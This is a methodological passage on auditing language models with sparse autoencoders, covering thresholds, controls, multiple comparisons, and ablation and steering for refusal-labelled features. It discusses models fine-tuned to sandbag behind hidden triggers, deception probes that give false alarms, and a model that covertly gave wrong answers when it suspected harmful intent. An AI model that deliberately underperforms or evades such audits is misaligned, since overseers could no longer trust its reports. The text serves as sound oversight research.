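An SAE gives the feature one activation per token, but the comparison needs a single yes or no per prompt. The auditor has to choose which tokens to include, how to combine (pool) their activations, and what threshold counts as firing. With three sets of tokens, two ways of pooling and ten thresholds, there are 60 versions of the result. Some will look better than others by luck, so the auditor should choose one before seeing how any of them performs.

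The template tokens just before the answer are the natural place to test whether a feature predicts refusals, since refusal features tend to peak there. In a log with many turns, these tokens appear before each of the model's turns. Activations during the answer are worth recording separately, because a feature that fires only after the model has written "I can't" detects a refusal but doesn't predict it.

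Pooling a feature's activations across tokens can hide a real signal or create a false one. Suppose a feature activates at 6 on one template token and at zero on the other 299 tokens. Its maximum is 6, but its mean is only 0.02, which might fall below the threshold. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo and colleagues tried selecting features by how differently they activated on harmful and harmless prompts. Features selected by the difference in mean activation were much worse at controlling refusal than those selected by the difference in maximum activation.

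The maximum has its own weakness, because longer texts give a feature more chances to fire. If a feature fires at random on one token in 1,000, it will fire at least once in 5% of 50-token refusals and 63% of 1,000-token answers. Taking the maximum over a short, fixed set of template tokens avoids this. Yeo and colleagues also left out the start-of-text marker, where activations are abnormally large.

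The auditor can use half the prompts to set the threshold and the other half to measure the result. All versions of a prompt should go in the same half. Zhang and colleagues had to withdraw a result because they had computed a direction for harmfulness from plain prompts and then used it to score encoded versions of the same prompts. The direction had separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in all four models.

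When a model can decode a prompt, its activations resemble those for the plain version. The direction's scores could therefore have reflected the individual prompts it had been fitted to. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts left out of the fitting. Harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones between 62% and 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same method had done better on unseen plain prompts. A comparison with shuffled labels had not revealed the problem. The researchers withdrew the claim and reported only the models' behaviour. They add that their method was correlational, since they had not intervened on the direction to see whether refusals changed.

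They also acknowledge that they set every threshold on the same 200 prompts they used for the results. Weidener and colleagues took a better approach by fixing their prompts and specifying their statistical tests before running any of the models.

### Precision, sensitivity and the false-fire rate

With the codes and the threshold in place, each prompt falls into one of four groups, according to whether the feature fired and whether the model refused. Sensitivity $s$ is the share of refusals in which the feature fired. The false-fire rate $f$ is the share of the other answers in which it fired. If the model refuses a share $r$ of the prompts, then

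$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose a feature has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-fire rate of 10%. The table shows how it performs on 10,000 prompts as the share of refusals changes.

| Share of refusals | Fires on refusals | Fires on other answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |
| 10% | 950 | 900 | 51.4% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 90.5% |

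The feature is the same in every row. An auditor who validates it on a balanced set will report a precision of about 90%. If the model then refuses 1% of the audit prompts, more than nine in ten activations will be false positives. Even 50% precision on those prompts would require a false-fire rate below 1%. The feature is still informative, because a prompt on which it fires is almost nine times as likely as average to be refused. However, the model will probably answer that prompt.

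Yeo and colleagues' results show the same effect. They trained a classifier on the activations of their refusal features and tested it on a balanced mixture of blunt harmful requests and disguised ones that the model had answered. For Gemma-2-2B, it correctly classified 88% of the blunt requests and 85% of the disguised ones. An ordinary classifier trained on all the activations correctly classified only 52% of the disguised requests, which is good evidence that the features follow refusal more closely than harm. If we count the blunt requests as refusals, the sensitivity is 88% and the false-fire rate is 15%. Precision is then about 85% on the balanced set, but would be under 6% if the model refused 1% of prompts. The false-fire rate may well be lower on everyday prompts than on disguised harmful ones, but the auditor would have to measure it.

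Youden's J, a common summary, is sensitivity minus the false-fire rate. It does not depend on how common refusals are, so it is useful for comparing features across prompt sets. For the same reason, it does not show the problem in the table, where J is 0.85 in every row that contains both refusals and other answers.

Studies of over-refusal use some of these terms differently. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), a false positive is a harmless request that the model refuses, so precision describes the model's behavior rather than a feature.

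Small counts need a margin of error. If an auditor finds no refusals in 600 transcripts, the true rate could still be above zero. A model that refuses a share $p$ of prompts would produce no refusals in 600 with probability $(1-p)^{600}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/600} \approx 0.005$$

If none of 600 transcripts contains a refusal, the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is about 0.5%, or up to 500 refusals in 100,000 conversations. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of transcripts. The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent, so 600 runs of the same few tests justify less confidence than 600 different prompts.

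Feature 57634 probably fired in 596 test logs, and Taylor and colleagues reported no explicit refusals in them. By the same calculation, its precision for explicit refusals on tests like these is probably below about 0.5%. Its precision on other kinds of prompt is unknown.

The uncertainty in a feature's measured sensitivity depends on the number of refusals, however many other prompts there are. If a feature fires on 75 out of 75 refusals, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 95% to 100% (by the Wilson method, which works well near 0% and 100%). If it fires on five out of five, the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

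### A biosecurity study that recorded both

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) compared refusal features with models' answers to biology questions. He tested five small open models on 75 prompts, of which 23 were harmless, 30 were dual-use, and 22 were close to hazardous topics. He built the project at a weekend hackathon and describes the results as preliminary.

The clearest result is that Gemma 4 E2B-IT refused 65 of the 75 prompts in its chat template and none without it. A validation can therefore get many refusals or none from the same questions, depending on the prompt format. The model also refused none when DeLeeuw limited answers to 80 tokens. He suggests that it needs room to express a refusal, but most refusals are recognisable from their first few words, so the way responses were coded may partly explain the result.

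Elsewhere in the study, a bug in the judging program mislabelled 29 of Gemma 2 2B-IT's 75 answers as refusals. The corrected labels included no refusals and showed that the model had hedged on all 22 prompts close to hazardous topics. Many of the prompts described a category rather than making an actual request. When DeLeeuw wrote 300 explicit requests, the same model refused 107 and answered 193.

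To compare the answers with the model's internals, DeLeeuw grouped SAE features into five categories: biology, hazards, refusal, hedging and deception. He then calculated a divergence score:

$$D = 1 - \cos(f,\; T^{\top} s)$$

Here $f$ is the list of five category activations, and $s$ describes how the judge coded the answer. The matrix $T$ converts that code into the activations one would expect to accompany it. A score near zero means that the activations match the answer, and a higher score means that they don't. In Gemma 4, the 59 answers that complied had a mean score of 0.896 and the 16 refusals had a mean of 0.249, with no overlap. (This run has far fewer refusals than the 65 reported for the chat template, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

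DeLeeuw regards the gap of 0.647 as the best evidence that $D$ distinguishes refusals from compliance. But the formula includes the judge's code, so the score can separate the two groups even if the activations do not. Suppose $f$ were identical for all 75 prompts, with a cosine of 0.751 with the pattern expected for refusals and 0.104 with the pattern expected for compliance. Every refusal would score 1 − 0.751 = 0.249, and every compliant answer would score 1 − 0.104 = 0.896, exactly the reported means. The real scores hardly varied within each group, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.001, which suggests that $f$ was almost constant. If so, the model's activations were closer to the refusal pattern than to the compliance pattern even on the 59 prompts it answered.

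DeLeeuw's results call for caution for other reasons too. He trained the Gemma 4 SAE in about 35 minutes and had not validated it as a detector of hazards. He chose the features in each category statistically, and many of the leading ones represented general technical vocabulary. In the main Gemma 2 experiment, he fitted $T$ to the same 75 prompts he was scoring. When he fitted it to differently worded prompts, the order reversed, and harmless prompts scored as more divergent than hazardous ones.

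The simpler counts from Gemma 2 are more useful to an auditor. On the 300 explicit requests, DeLeeuw recorded whether refusal features were active while the model complied:

| Requests (100 of each) | Model complied | Refusal features active despite compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology | 84 | 82 |
| Good and bad uses | 76 | 76 |
| Close to hazardous topics | 33 | 33 |

If the program flagged only answers that complied, which DeLeeuw says still needs confirming, the refusal features were active in 191 of 193 such answers, a false-fire rate of 99%. Even if they were also active in all 107 refusals, their precision would be 107 out of 298, or 35.9%, barely above the 35.7% from calling every answer a refusal. DeLeeuw suggests they may be detecting biology. A higher threshold might better separate refusals from compliant answers, but the study does not report results for one.

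## Comparing against control prompts, reference models and chance

In DeLeeuw's study, refusal features were active in almost every answer to a biology question, so an auditor would learn nothing from seeing them active in one more. An activation counts as evidence only if it is unusual compared with other prompts, other models or chance. Whether it seems unusual depends on which comparison the auditor chooses, and a poor choice can produce a false signal or hide a real one.

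### Control prompts

A control distribution should show how active a feature is when the model behaves normally. In the auditing game, the blue team calibrated its deception probes with a small set of ready-made chats, including a greeting, a question about the capital of France and a request for a short Python function. The team had trained the probes to distinguish a model told to play an honest person from one told to play a dishonest person.

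Maple, a harmless model, had high probe scores compared with one set of chats, which added to Taylor and colleagues' suspicion. When they later compared its scores with those from the larger and more varied set of Alpaca prompts instead, the scores no longer looked high.

Ordinary texts can look unusual when the control set is small. If a test log comes from the same population as $n$ control texts, the chance that it scores higher than all of them is $1/(n+1)$, which is 17% with five control texts and 1% with 100. Even with a large control set, testing many logs produces some false alarms. About six of 600 ordinary logs will exceed the 99th percentile of the controls.

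The content of the control prompts matters as well as their number. Suppose a refusal-labelled feature has a mean activation of 2.0 on the logs of a hacking exercise. The invented figures below show how far above normal that activation looks against four different control sets.

| Control prompts | Mean activation | Excess on the hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Greetings and trivia | 0.1 | 1.9 |
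| Everyday instructions | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Programming tasks with the same tools | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Hacking questions that the model answers fully | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the excess disappears when the last set of prompts is the control, because the feature responds to the subject of hacking. If the control had been everyday instructions, the auditor would have remained suspicious. Something similar may have happened with feature 57634. It was outside the top 20 on the Alpaca prompts, so comparing against them makes the false positive more convincing, because the feature seems to respond specifically to being tested.

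If the model also withholds its knowledge on the closely matched hacking questions, the control set contains the behaviour under investigation, and the comparison removes the real signal along with the false one. Taylor and colleagues describe a trade-off between choosing prompts on which the model is surely not sandbagging and choosing prompts that resemble the tests. Deception on the control prompts would make the model's scores elsewhere look low by comparison. An auditor can reduce this risk by reporting results against both a distant control set and a close one.

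Control prompts also don't correct for a habit that appears mainly on the tests. In other models in the game, harmless writing habits triggered the deception probes. The blue team could see which passages triggered them but had no straightforward way to correct the scores.

The probes gave a stronger signal for Cedar. Its probe scores on the tests were higher than those of the reference model, the original Llama model, and Cedar itself with the sandbagging switched off. The difference remained when the researchers compared only correct answers or only wrong ones. But one result did not fit, because in tic-tac-toe the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

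### A feature that rose only after an adjustment

Feature 17006 in the SAE from the auditing game is labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". An auditor looking for a model that knowingly gives wrong answers would be interested in it. Taylor and colleagues found that it was more active in Cedar and Oak than in the original model on the tests, but only after they shifted the activations so that the models' medians on the Alpaca prompts were equal.

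If $T$ is a model's typical activation on the tests and $C$ its median on the control prompts, the adjusted difference between Cedar and the original is

$$(T_{Cedar} - C_{Cedar}) - (T_{orig} - C_{orig}) = (T_{Cedar} - T_{orig}) + (C_{orig} - C_{Cedar})$$

On the Alpaca prompts, the feature was 1.01 units less active in Cedar, so the last bracket adds 1.01. Cedar would look elevated by 1.01 even if the feature were equally active in both models on the tests.

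The adjustment is reasonable if fine-tuning lowered the feature by the same amount on all text. If fine-tuning only made Cedar less likely to admit possible errors in everyday chat, the adjustment creates a difference unrelated to the tests. Adding a constant is also a poor fit for SAE features because it makes a feature look active on texts where it never fired. A second control set of harmless tasks in the same format as the tests would help test whether the adjustment is justified. It would be easier to defend if the feature were also about 1.01 units lower in Cedar on those tasks.

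Other results make feature 17006 look less like a sign of sandbagging. It was not among the most active features, and its activity was only weakly related to how much Cedar sandbagged on each test.

Oak allows an even better comparison because its two conditions have the same weights and almost the same text. Its hidden trigger was the indentation of the list of tools in the prompt. Oak underperformed with four spaces and regained its ability with two. Feature 17006 showed no significant difference between the two conditions, so its elevation in Oak probably came from some other effect of fine-tuning. In Cedar, the feature was more active with sandbagging on than off, but again only after the adjustment. An auditor would not know the trigger, so they could not make either comparison.

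### Using one SAE on related models

Taylor and colleagues could compare feature 17006 across three models because they used the same SAE on all of them, a common practice when the fine-tuning was slight. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the original model's SAE to measure how fine-tuning changes the model, on the grounds that any change in the features must come from the model because the SAE stays fixed.

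This is true, but the change need not concern the concept in the label. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activations on all text. Before ReLU, the value of feature $i$ then changes from $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ to

$$w_i \cdot (x + \delta) + b_i = (w_i \cdot x + b_i) + w_i \cdot \delta$$

Every feature whose encoder weights point along $\delta$ becomes more active on every prompt, whatever the feature's label. This could explain why a few features dominated the Alpaca prompts in Cedar and Oak. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an auditor could by subtracting the average difference between the two models' activations on the control prompts and then running the SAE again.

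Before comparing features, an auditor should check that the SAE still fits the altered model. Two useful measures are the share of activation variance the SAE leaves unexplained and the average number of active features per token. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports both for models with some of their weights removed. An SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model. With half the weights removed, it left 2.4% unexplained under one pruning method and 7.7% under another, which simply removed the smallest weights. The second method also reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5, so a ranking of features would mean something quite different than in the original model.

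No fixed threshold separates a good fit from a bad one. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAE left 26.7% unexplained even in the unaltered model, so the auditor should compare the altered model with its original. Taylor and colleagues do not report this check for Cedar or Oak.

An auditor who relies on one labelled feature needs more than an SAE that fits the model well. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows models through several generations of training on their own outputs. The original SAEs fitted each generation worse than the last, and the activations changed most in the deeper layers. Further training of the SAEs removed most of the reconstruction gap. In the Pythia models, however, classifiers that used only the top few features remained worse than before. Classifiers that used all the features did not, because the information had moved to other features.

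### Comparing models with different SAEs

The blue team's trusted reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has its own SAE. Feature 57634 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 57634 in another, because the numbering depends on the random values that training starts from. Matching features by label is also unreliable, since many features can share a label.

Two SAEs trained on the same model and the same data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting values. For one part of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

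Features that reappear when an SAE is retrained seem to matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to recur in a newly trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output. Unstable features had little individual effect, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. An auditor should therefore give less weight to a refusal-labelled feature that has no close match in a second SAE. Features that match in direction may still differ in meaning, though. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, leaves open whether the same label applies to a matched feature.

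One way around the problem is to train a single dictionary on several models. A crosscoder does this for an original model and its fine-tuned version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines this method. The penalty that keeps most features inactive can make a concept look specific to one of the two models when it isn't.

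*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* extends the idea to a panel of models. The researchers train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models from different developers and label the features once. To add a new model, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a linear map from the dictionary's features to the new model's activations. They then train a separate SAE on what the map fails to reconstruct, which gives the auditor a list of features that the panel does not account for.

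The atlas computes a feature's activation on a prompt from the panel models, not from the new one. If a refusal feature in the atlas fires on a hacking log, this shows how the panel models process that text. It is evidence about the new model only if the fitted map gives the feature substantial weight there, or if another test connects the feature with the new model's behaviour. Knowing how the panel models respond could help reduce false positives, because a refusal feature that fires on the same logs in four ordinary models is a poor reason to suspect a fifth.

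To test the method, the researchers implanted three hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert, in versions of Mistral and Qwen. In all six cases, the feature for the hidden objective ranked first in the second SAE. On Mistral, the highest-ranking related feature was 12th in an ordinary SAE and ninth in a crosscoder. These objectives suited the method because they were unlike anything in the panel. Sandbagging by imitating a weaker model might stand out less.

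The atlas left 59% of the variance unexplained in Mistral and 73% in Qwen when these models were outside the panel. Much of what the second SAE receives may therefore be ordinary processing that the atlas reconstructs badly. With Qwen in the panel, its figure was 53%, so what counts as unusual depends partly on which models the auditor chose, and a fault shared by all the panel models would look normal.

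### How often luck produces an alarming feature

Some feature always ranks first, and an SAE with 65,536 features may have dozens with alarming labels. If it has 48, and every feature is equally likely to reach the top ten, the chance that at least one of the 48 does is only about 0.7%.

But most features barely fire in a given set of logs. If only 1,500 features are active enough to rank near the top, and all 48 are among them, the chance rises to 28% for the top ten and 81% for the top 50. If the SAE was trained on chatbot conversations and the logs are also conversations, labels about refusing or hedging are probably overrepresented among these active features.

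The problem is worse when an auditor tests features for a significant difference between the test logs and the controls. At the usual 5% level, 65,536 features with no real difference would produce about 3,277 significant results. The 48 alarming ones would produce 2.4 on average, and if the features were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{48} \approx 0.915$$

If the auditor tests them separately on each of five tests, there are 240 comparisons, and luck alone produces about 12 significant results.

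The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. An auditor who lists 48 features in advance needs a p-value below 0.05/48, or about 0.001. An auditor who scans the whole ranking and picks out an alarming label has in effect tested all 65,536 features, and needs a p-value below about 0.0000008. Writing the list first makes the test far more sensitive and needs no extra data.

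These corrections deal only with luck. Feature 57634 would probably pass any of them and still be a false positive.

### Knockoffs

The Bonferroni correction is so strict that it can miss real effects when there are thousands of features. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial decoys for the features.

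Each decoy imitates how its feature correlates with the other features, but it contains no additional information about the outcome. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the features and decoys together. For feature $j$, with weight $\beta_j$ and decoy weight $\tilde{\beta}_j$, the score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method chooses the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which

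$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -\tau}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge \tau} \le q$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept.

Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE with 32,768 features for the small model Pythia-70M. The outcome was whether a sentence was positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, the method selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of these could be expected to be false. For 129 to pass, at most 11 features can have scored at or below the negative threshold.

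Enkhbayar concludes that about three quarters of the features examined carry no relevant signal. That conclusion is too strong, because a relevant feature can fail the test when there is too little data or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also depends on decoys that closely match the real features. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE features are often exactly zero.

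For a refusal-labelled feature, the outcome would be whether the model refused, so the method needs many refusals and many answers, and the game's test logs can't be used. Enkhbayar's version also needs more prompts than features. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the formula selects either no features or at least ten, because even with no strongly negative scores, the estimated fraction of false positives is 1 divided by the number selected. Knockoffs can therefore help an auditor find a group of features associated with refusal, but they can't establish whether any single feature is a false positive. They test only association, so a feature for dangerous subjects could pass easily.

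### Random networks and harmless models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has a similar problem, because many of its methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

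One of its experiments trained probes to detect positive and negative film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. A feature that responds to words such as "exploit" and "password" could arise in the same way.

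McCann noted that SAEs are also affected. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs from trained and random versions of Pythia models of many sizes, and found that their label scores were similar in many cases. An SAE trained on a random network might contain a feature that fires on the text of refusals and gets a refusal label, even though the network cannot refuse anything.

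*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares partly random SAEs with fully trained ones. In one comparison, the researchers left the features' directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. It explained only 27% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained SAE. But a classifier that used its single best feature was right 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the fully trained SAE. With thousands of random directions to choose from, one will usually fit a given distinction fairly well.

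To turn such comparisons into a test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks that lack the mechanism in question and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of these networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 comparison networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Some versions of this comparison take little compute even for large models, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations at one layer.

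The paper acknowledges that random weights are a weak baseline. Beating them suggests that a feature reflects something the model learned, but that may not be sandbagging, since Llama learned about hacking, politeness and refusals without learning to sandbag. Failing to beat them does not show that the information is absent, because the words themselves may contain it.

To conclude that a model is sandbagging, auditors should compare it with harmless fine-tuned models, which the game's SAE analysis lacked. Its only harmless model was the original Llama, so by this formula even a feature that was far more active in Cedar would have a p-value of 1/2. Reaching 0.05 would require nineteen harmless fine-tuned versions. Few auditors will have that many, but three or four would show whether refusal-labelled features commonly become more active after harmless training.

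*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. An auditor can therefore scan a ranking to decide what to investigate, as long as they make the comparisons before drawing a conclusion.

### A minimum set of comparisons

Before treating a refusal-labelled feature as unusually active, an auditor should do the following:

1. List the features or labels that would count as suspicious before looking at any ranking, and correct for the length of the list.
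2. Measure the feature on at least 100 varied everyday prompts, with the audit's own template and system prompt.
3. Measure it on harmless tasks with the same subject and format as the tests, including some that the model demonstrably completes well.
4. Run the same SAE on the same tests with the original model and, if possible, several harmless fine-tuned versions. Report how well the SAE fits each model, and give the activations before and after any adjustment.
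5. Compare the feature with a random sample of features that fire about as often on the control prompts. If many of them rise just as much on the tests, the increase is not specific to refusal.

If the original model is unavailable, the auditor can't tell whether fine-tuning changed the feature, and should say so. The auditor can still use a reference model with a different SAE to check whether the tests produce refusal-like activity in an ordinary model, but it is not a substitute for the original.

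For feature 57634, the third comparison is the most likely to expose the false positive, but Taylor and colleagues do not report one.

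## Testing whether the feature changes the answer

A refusal-labelled feature can predict refusals, and be far more active than in any control, without influencing what the model writes. To test for influence, an auditor has to change the feature's activation on prompts where it fired but the model didn't refuse, and see whether the answers change. If removing the feature leaves the answers the same, it probably played no part in them. If they become fuller or more accurate, the feature was suppressing something, and its label was closer to the truth than it seemed from the transcripts.

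### Ablation and steering

At a token where the feature has activation $a$ and direction $d$, the auditor replaces the model's activations $x$ with

$$x' = x + (\tau - a)\,d$$

where $\tau$ is the activation the auditor wants the feature to have. Setting $\tau$ to zero ablates the feature. A value above $a$ steers up, and a value below $a$ steers down. The formula leaves the rest of $x$ alone, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing $x$ with the SAE's whole reconstruction would discard that part and could change the answers for reasons unrelated to the feature.

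| Intervention | What a change in the answers suggests | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The feature was affecting these answers at its natural strength | No change may mean that other features took over |
| Steering up | A stronger activation could affect the answers | The feature may do nothing at its natural strength |
| Steering down, below zero | Pushing against the feature's direction affects the answers | Features never have negative activations naturally, so the push may have effects that the feature's absence does not |

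Ablation comes closest to answering the auditor's question, because it tests the effect of the feature's actual activation. In the invented model that answered a question about household cleaners, ablating the refusal feature lowered the chance of a refusal from 4.7% to 0.2%. Tripling the feature's activation from 4 to 12 would raise that chance to 95.3%. An auditor who only increased the activation would conclude that the feature controls the answer, although the model answers nearly every time whether or not the feature is ablated.

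Steering a feature up is also a weak test, because most features tested this way can raise refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest push along a feature's direction that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. At some strength, steering achieved this for all 300 features tested in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for 88 of 100 in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers had picked features that were more active on such prompts than on neutral text and had at least a slight effect on the output, so random features might do worse. But an auditor would pick suspicious features in much the same way. Features with many close neighbours in direction tended to need less steering. The researchers suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, in which case part of the effect comes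 from the neighbouring features.

Features that are active during a refusal don't necessarily cause it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens while the small model Phi-3 Mini refused to write a manual for a petrol bomb. They then held each feature at an activation of 12, one at a time, and measured refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Only eight features raised this rate by more than five percentage points, and 39 didn't raise it at all.

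Ablation can miss a feature that matters. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports that some features that contribute to refusal were inactive until other features were ablated, and then became active and compensated for the loss. An auditor who finds that ablating one feature has no effect should therefore also ablate related features together.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) moderately suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B, for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the content. Five other sets of three features, matched for total strength, never produced this pattern in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways.

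The same study shows the risk of testing a feature at only one strength. The self-disclaimer feature got its label because it fired most on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, raising the feature should produce more disclaimers and lowering it fewer. The table shows how many of Qwen's answers to questions about its own nature contained a disclaimer.

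| Steering | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| Strongly down | 3.1% |
| Down | 72.9% |
| None | 87.5% |
| Up | 34.4% |
| Strongly up | 0% |

Raising the disclaimer feature removed disclaimers. The model wrote in a contemplative voice instead, but most of those answers were repetitive, so damage to the text may explain part of the change. The result was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where lowering a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and made the model speak as "we" in every answer, while the text stayed as varied as usual. An auditor who had only lowered the feature would have thought the label was confirmed.

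An effect of exactly zero is a reason to check the code. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a toy model in which the first version of the code steered in the wrong direction. This pushed the output into a range that ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Another simple check is to ablate a feature on a prompt where it never fires. This should change nothing, so any difference comes from a bug or random variation between runs.

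### Controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its answers, so the auditor needs to know what an unrelated change of the same size does. *REINS* (2026) uses a common control, setting the same number of randomly chosen features to zero without using labels for harm or refusal. For steering, Joad and colleagues used both random feature sets of equal size and random directions as controls.

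Random features are a fair control for ablation only if they are active on the same prompts. A feature drawn at random from a dictionary of 65,536 is almost certainly inactive at any given token, so ablating it does nothing, and the suspicious feature will look influential by comparison. The auditor should draw the controls from features with similar activations on the same tokens.

Suppose a model scores 61% on a test, and ablating a refusal-labelled feature raises this to 64%. The auditor then ablates 19 other active features, one at a time, and the score changes by between −3 and +4 points. The 3-point gain falls within this range, so it is unremarkable. If ablating the refusal feature had raised the score to 75%, the gain would have been larger than for any of the 19 controls, giving a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

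The effect of an intervention depends on the layer as well as the strength. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out that an intervention spread over all layers isn't comparable with one of the same total size at a single layer. They also found that strong interventions can produce garbled text that an automated judge misclassifies, so they counted only coherent answers and checked their main results with another judge.

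Coherence checks can fail too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for loops and very short answers, missed the damage in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Random directions also made the text less varied, so even the control condition does some harm. An auditor should read a sample of the altered answers before trusting any automatic score.

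A feature with an unrelated label is another useful control, especially alongside a test of general performance. O'Brien and colleagues used both when they steered Phi-3 Mini with feature 22373, the one that raised refusals most. Holding the feature at 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts in the WildGuard collection from 58.3% to 96.0%, and of safe prompts from 6.0% to 68.4%. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 82.5% to 35.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers found no refusals in the answers to these tests.

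O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the accuracy losses probably reflect a general limitation of steering with features, not a trade-off specific to safety. Steering with a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than steering with the refusal feature. The model steered with the refusal feature also chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other option, which suggests damage rather than selective withholding. To an auditor, the result could still look like covert refusal, because amplifying the refusal feature makes scores collapse without the model ever declining to answer.

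### Wrong answers without a refusal

The Phi-3 Mini result came from forcing a feature to an unnatural strength. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a refusal feature changed answers at its natural strength, and the model did not openly refuse.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. They then added a statement before each question, suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions). Guessing would give about 50%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model was guessing or was reliably wrong on about half the questions.

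Even with the harmful context, a feature that normally fires on correct answers was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The model apparently still represented which answer was correct but didn't use that information.

The model might also have selected the right option as usual, only for a later layer to reverse the choice. On multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads carry information from the selected option to the point where the model answers. When the intent was harmful, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the interference must have occurred by that stage.

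A head attends more strongly to an earlier token when the query computed at the current position better matches the key computed at that token. Normally, features for needing an answer in the query and features for correct answers in the key together raise attention to the right option. Under harmful intent, a refusal feature in the query also interacted with harm-detection features in the keys, lowering attention. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had no significant interaction with the correct-answer features. It seems to have steered attention away from whatever the model represented as harmful, which was often the right answer.

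Goel and colleagues call this the "refuse-and-redirect" feature. In a broad collection of text, it fires where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Lowering this feature restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. Lowering it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same result. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for this recovery, because a damaged model would tend to guess, which would have kept accuracy near 50%.

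The researchers also tested the reverse by strengthening the harm-detection feature on the wrong option, so that it appeared more harmful to the model. Accuracy rose to 81%. Weakening the same feature on the correct option did not consistently help. They suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers or with several features, so that weakening this one feature is not enough. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

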